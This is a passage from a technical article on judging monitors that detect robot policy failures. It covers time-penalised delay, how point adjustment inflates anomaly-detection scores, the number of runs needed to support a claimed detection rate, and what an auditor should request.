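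| Failed run | Monitor A: alarm | A: penalised time | Monitor B: alarm | B: penalised time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 s | 0.2 | 24 s | 0.4 |
| 2 | 30 s | 0.5 | 36 s | 0.6 |
| 3 | none | 1.0 | 42 s | 0.7 |
| Average | 21 s (two runs) | 0.57 | 34 s | 0.57 |

Judged only by the alarms it raised, A looks 13 seconds faster. Once the missed run counts as 1, the two monitors tie.

Counting a miss as 1 assumes that something will detect the failure when time runs out. That is reasonable for a stalled arm, which only loses time, but far too lenient for a robot drifting towards a staircase, because an alarm after the fall is useless.

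A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run would have a perfect penalised time of 0. Seligmann and colleagues therefore plot the average penalised time against precision, the share of alarmed runs that failed, across thresholds. They then measure the area under the curve, where lower is better. On their cups task with the X-VLA policy, STAC and their own plan score were almost equally accurate, with precision-recall areas of 0.98 and 0.97. But the time-penalised area was 0.42 for STAC and 0.28 for the plan score, so the plan score warned much earlier at the same precision.

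This measure doesn't require anyone to mark when each failure began, a largely arbitrary choice if the policy can retry. As with Römer and colleagues' figures, though, a low value may only mean that the faults began early. Detection delay is more informative when the engineer inserted the fault and so knows exactly when it started.

### Point adjustment

Many studies of anomaly detection in time series use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any frame in an anomalous stretch, the rule credits it with detecting the whole stretch. This makes some sense because an operator needs only one alarm to respond. But the rule still counts false flags one frame at a time, which greatly favours detectors that assign scores at random.

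Gim and Min (2023), in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, give a formula for the share of anomalous frames that a random detector gets credit for:

credited share = 1 − θᴺ

N is the number of frames in the stretch and θ is the probability that a random score stays below the threshold. If a detector flags 1% of frames at random across ten cup runs, one of which contains a 40-second stall (400 frames), the credited share is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98%. The table gives the resulting F1, a common F-score, calculated from the expected counts.

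| Scoring | Credited, of 400 anomalous frames | False flags, of 5,600 normal frames | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 4 | 56 | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 393 | 56 | 0.93 |

Scoring by run also counts a failed run as detected if the monitor raises a single alarm, but a single alarm makes a successful run count as a false alarm too. By the earlier calculation, this random detector would interrupt nearly every successful run, so its high false-alarm rate would show that it is a poor monitor.

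The effect is just as strong on real data. On recordings from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, Gim and Min found that point adjustment raised the F1 of random scores from 0.19 to 0.91. Two of the three published detectors they tested did worse than the random scores, at 0.76 and 0.83. Kim, Choi and colleagues had already warned in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that point adjustment produces misleading rankings. They also found that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods even without it.

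*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) still reports a point-adjusted F1, alongside a stricter version that gives credit only if the first hit comes within a few steps of the anomaly's start. *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) also uses a delay limit, which ranges from 3 steps on one dataset to 150 on another. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) objects that the choice of limit is subjective.

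For a robot, the time budget sets the maximum delay. In the staircase example, this was 3 seconds, or 30 frames. With that limit, the random detector's chance of being credited with a detection falls from 98% to 26%.

A bad detector is less likely to score well on newer measures, provided that the developer reports every attempt. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested several of these measures on 250 time series, counting how often random scores came within 10% of the best of six real detectors. A single random attempt did so on 4% of series by AUROC and 2% by the area under the precision-recall curve. When only the best of ten attempts was kept, the figures were 25% and 5%.

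AUROC is easy to inflate in these series because each contains only one anomaly, and the same would be true of a test with one failed cup run among many successful ones. If those runs were scored at random, the AUROC would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of ten attempts would average about 0.91. Lyu recommends using precision-recall measures and disclosing the number of attempts. Precision-recall measures help less in robot tests where half the runs fail, because random scores then have a precision-recall area of about 0.5.

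### What a small test can prove

Agia and colleagues' monitor Sentinel caught all ten failures in its real-robot test. If a monitor's true detection rate is p and the runs are independent, it catches all of n failures with probability pⁿ. The lowest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the monitor catches all ten failures in a test, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches more than 74% of failures like those. If it catches nine of the ten, that figure drops to 61%.

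Stronger claims need many more runs.

| Claimed detection rate | Failures needed with no misses | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The same numbers apply to false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires testing the monitor on 59 successful runs and getting no alarms. Getting no alarms in ten runs is compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

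These counts apply to each kind of fault separately. A monitor that catches 29 drops may still miss stalls, so claiming 90% detection for each of six behaviours takes at least 174 failed runs, 29 for each. The runs also have to be independent. Thirty edited copies of one recording are closer to one test than to thirty. For the same reason, Mittag and colleagues treat each separately trained policy as one observation, however many runs it produces.

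Comparing two monitors on the same runs can take fewer failures, because only the runs where they disagree matter. If the full monitor catches five failures that its one-frame version misses, and the reverse never happens, the probability of getting a result this one-sided by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%. With only two such failures, the probability is 1 in 4.

### What an auditor should ask for

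An auditor should ask the developer for:

- the single-frame detector's result on every type of test run, including the splice controls
- the monitor's results with its full window and with one frame, on the same runs
- the result of the pretend-fault test on successful runs
- the number of failed and successful runs for each behaviour on the list, with alarms counted at one fixed threshold
- the longest delay for each behaviour, next to its time budget
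- the number of versions and settings the developer tried, and whether the final test runs stayed unused until the end.

Several signs suggest that a monitor is temporal in name only:

- Shuffling the frames in a window barely changes its score, and neither does repeating a segment.
- The one-frame version catches nearly all the same failures.
- Most alarms come near the time limit, and a clock does as well.
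- The only evidence of accuracy is a point-adjusted F1.
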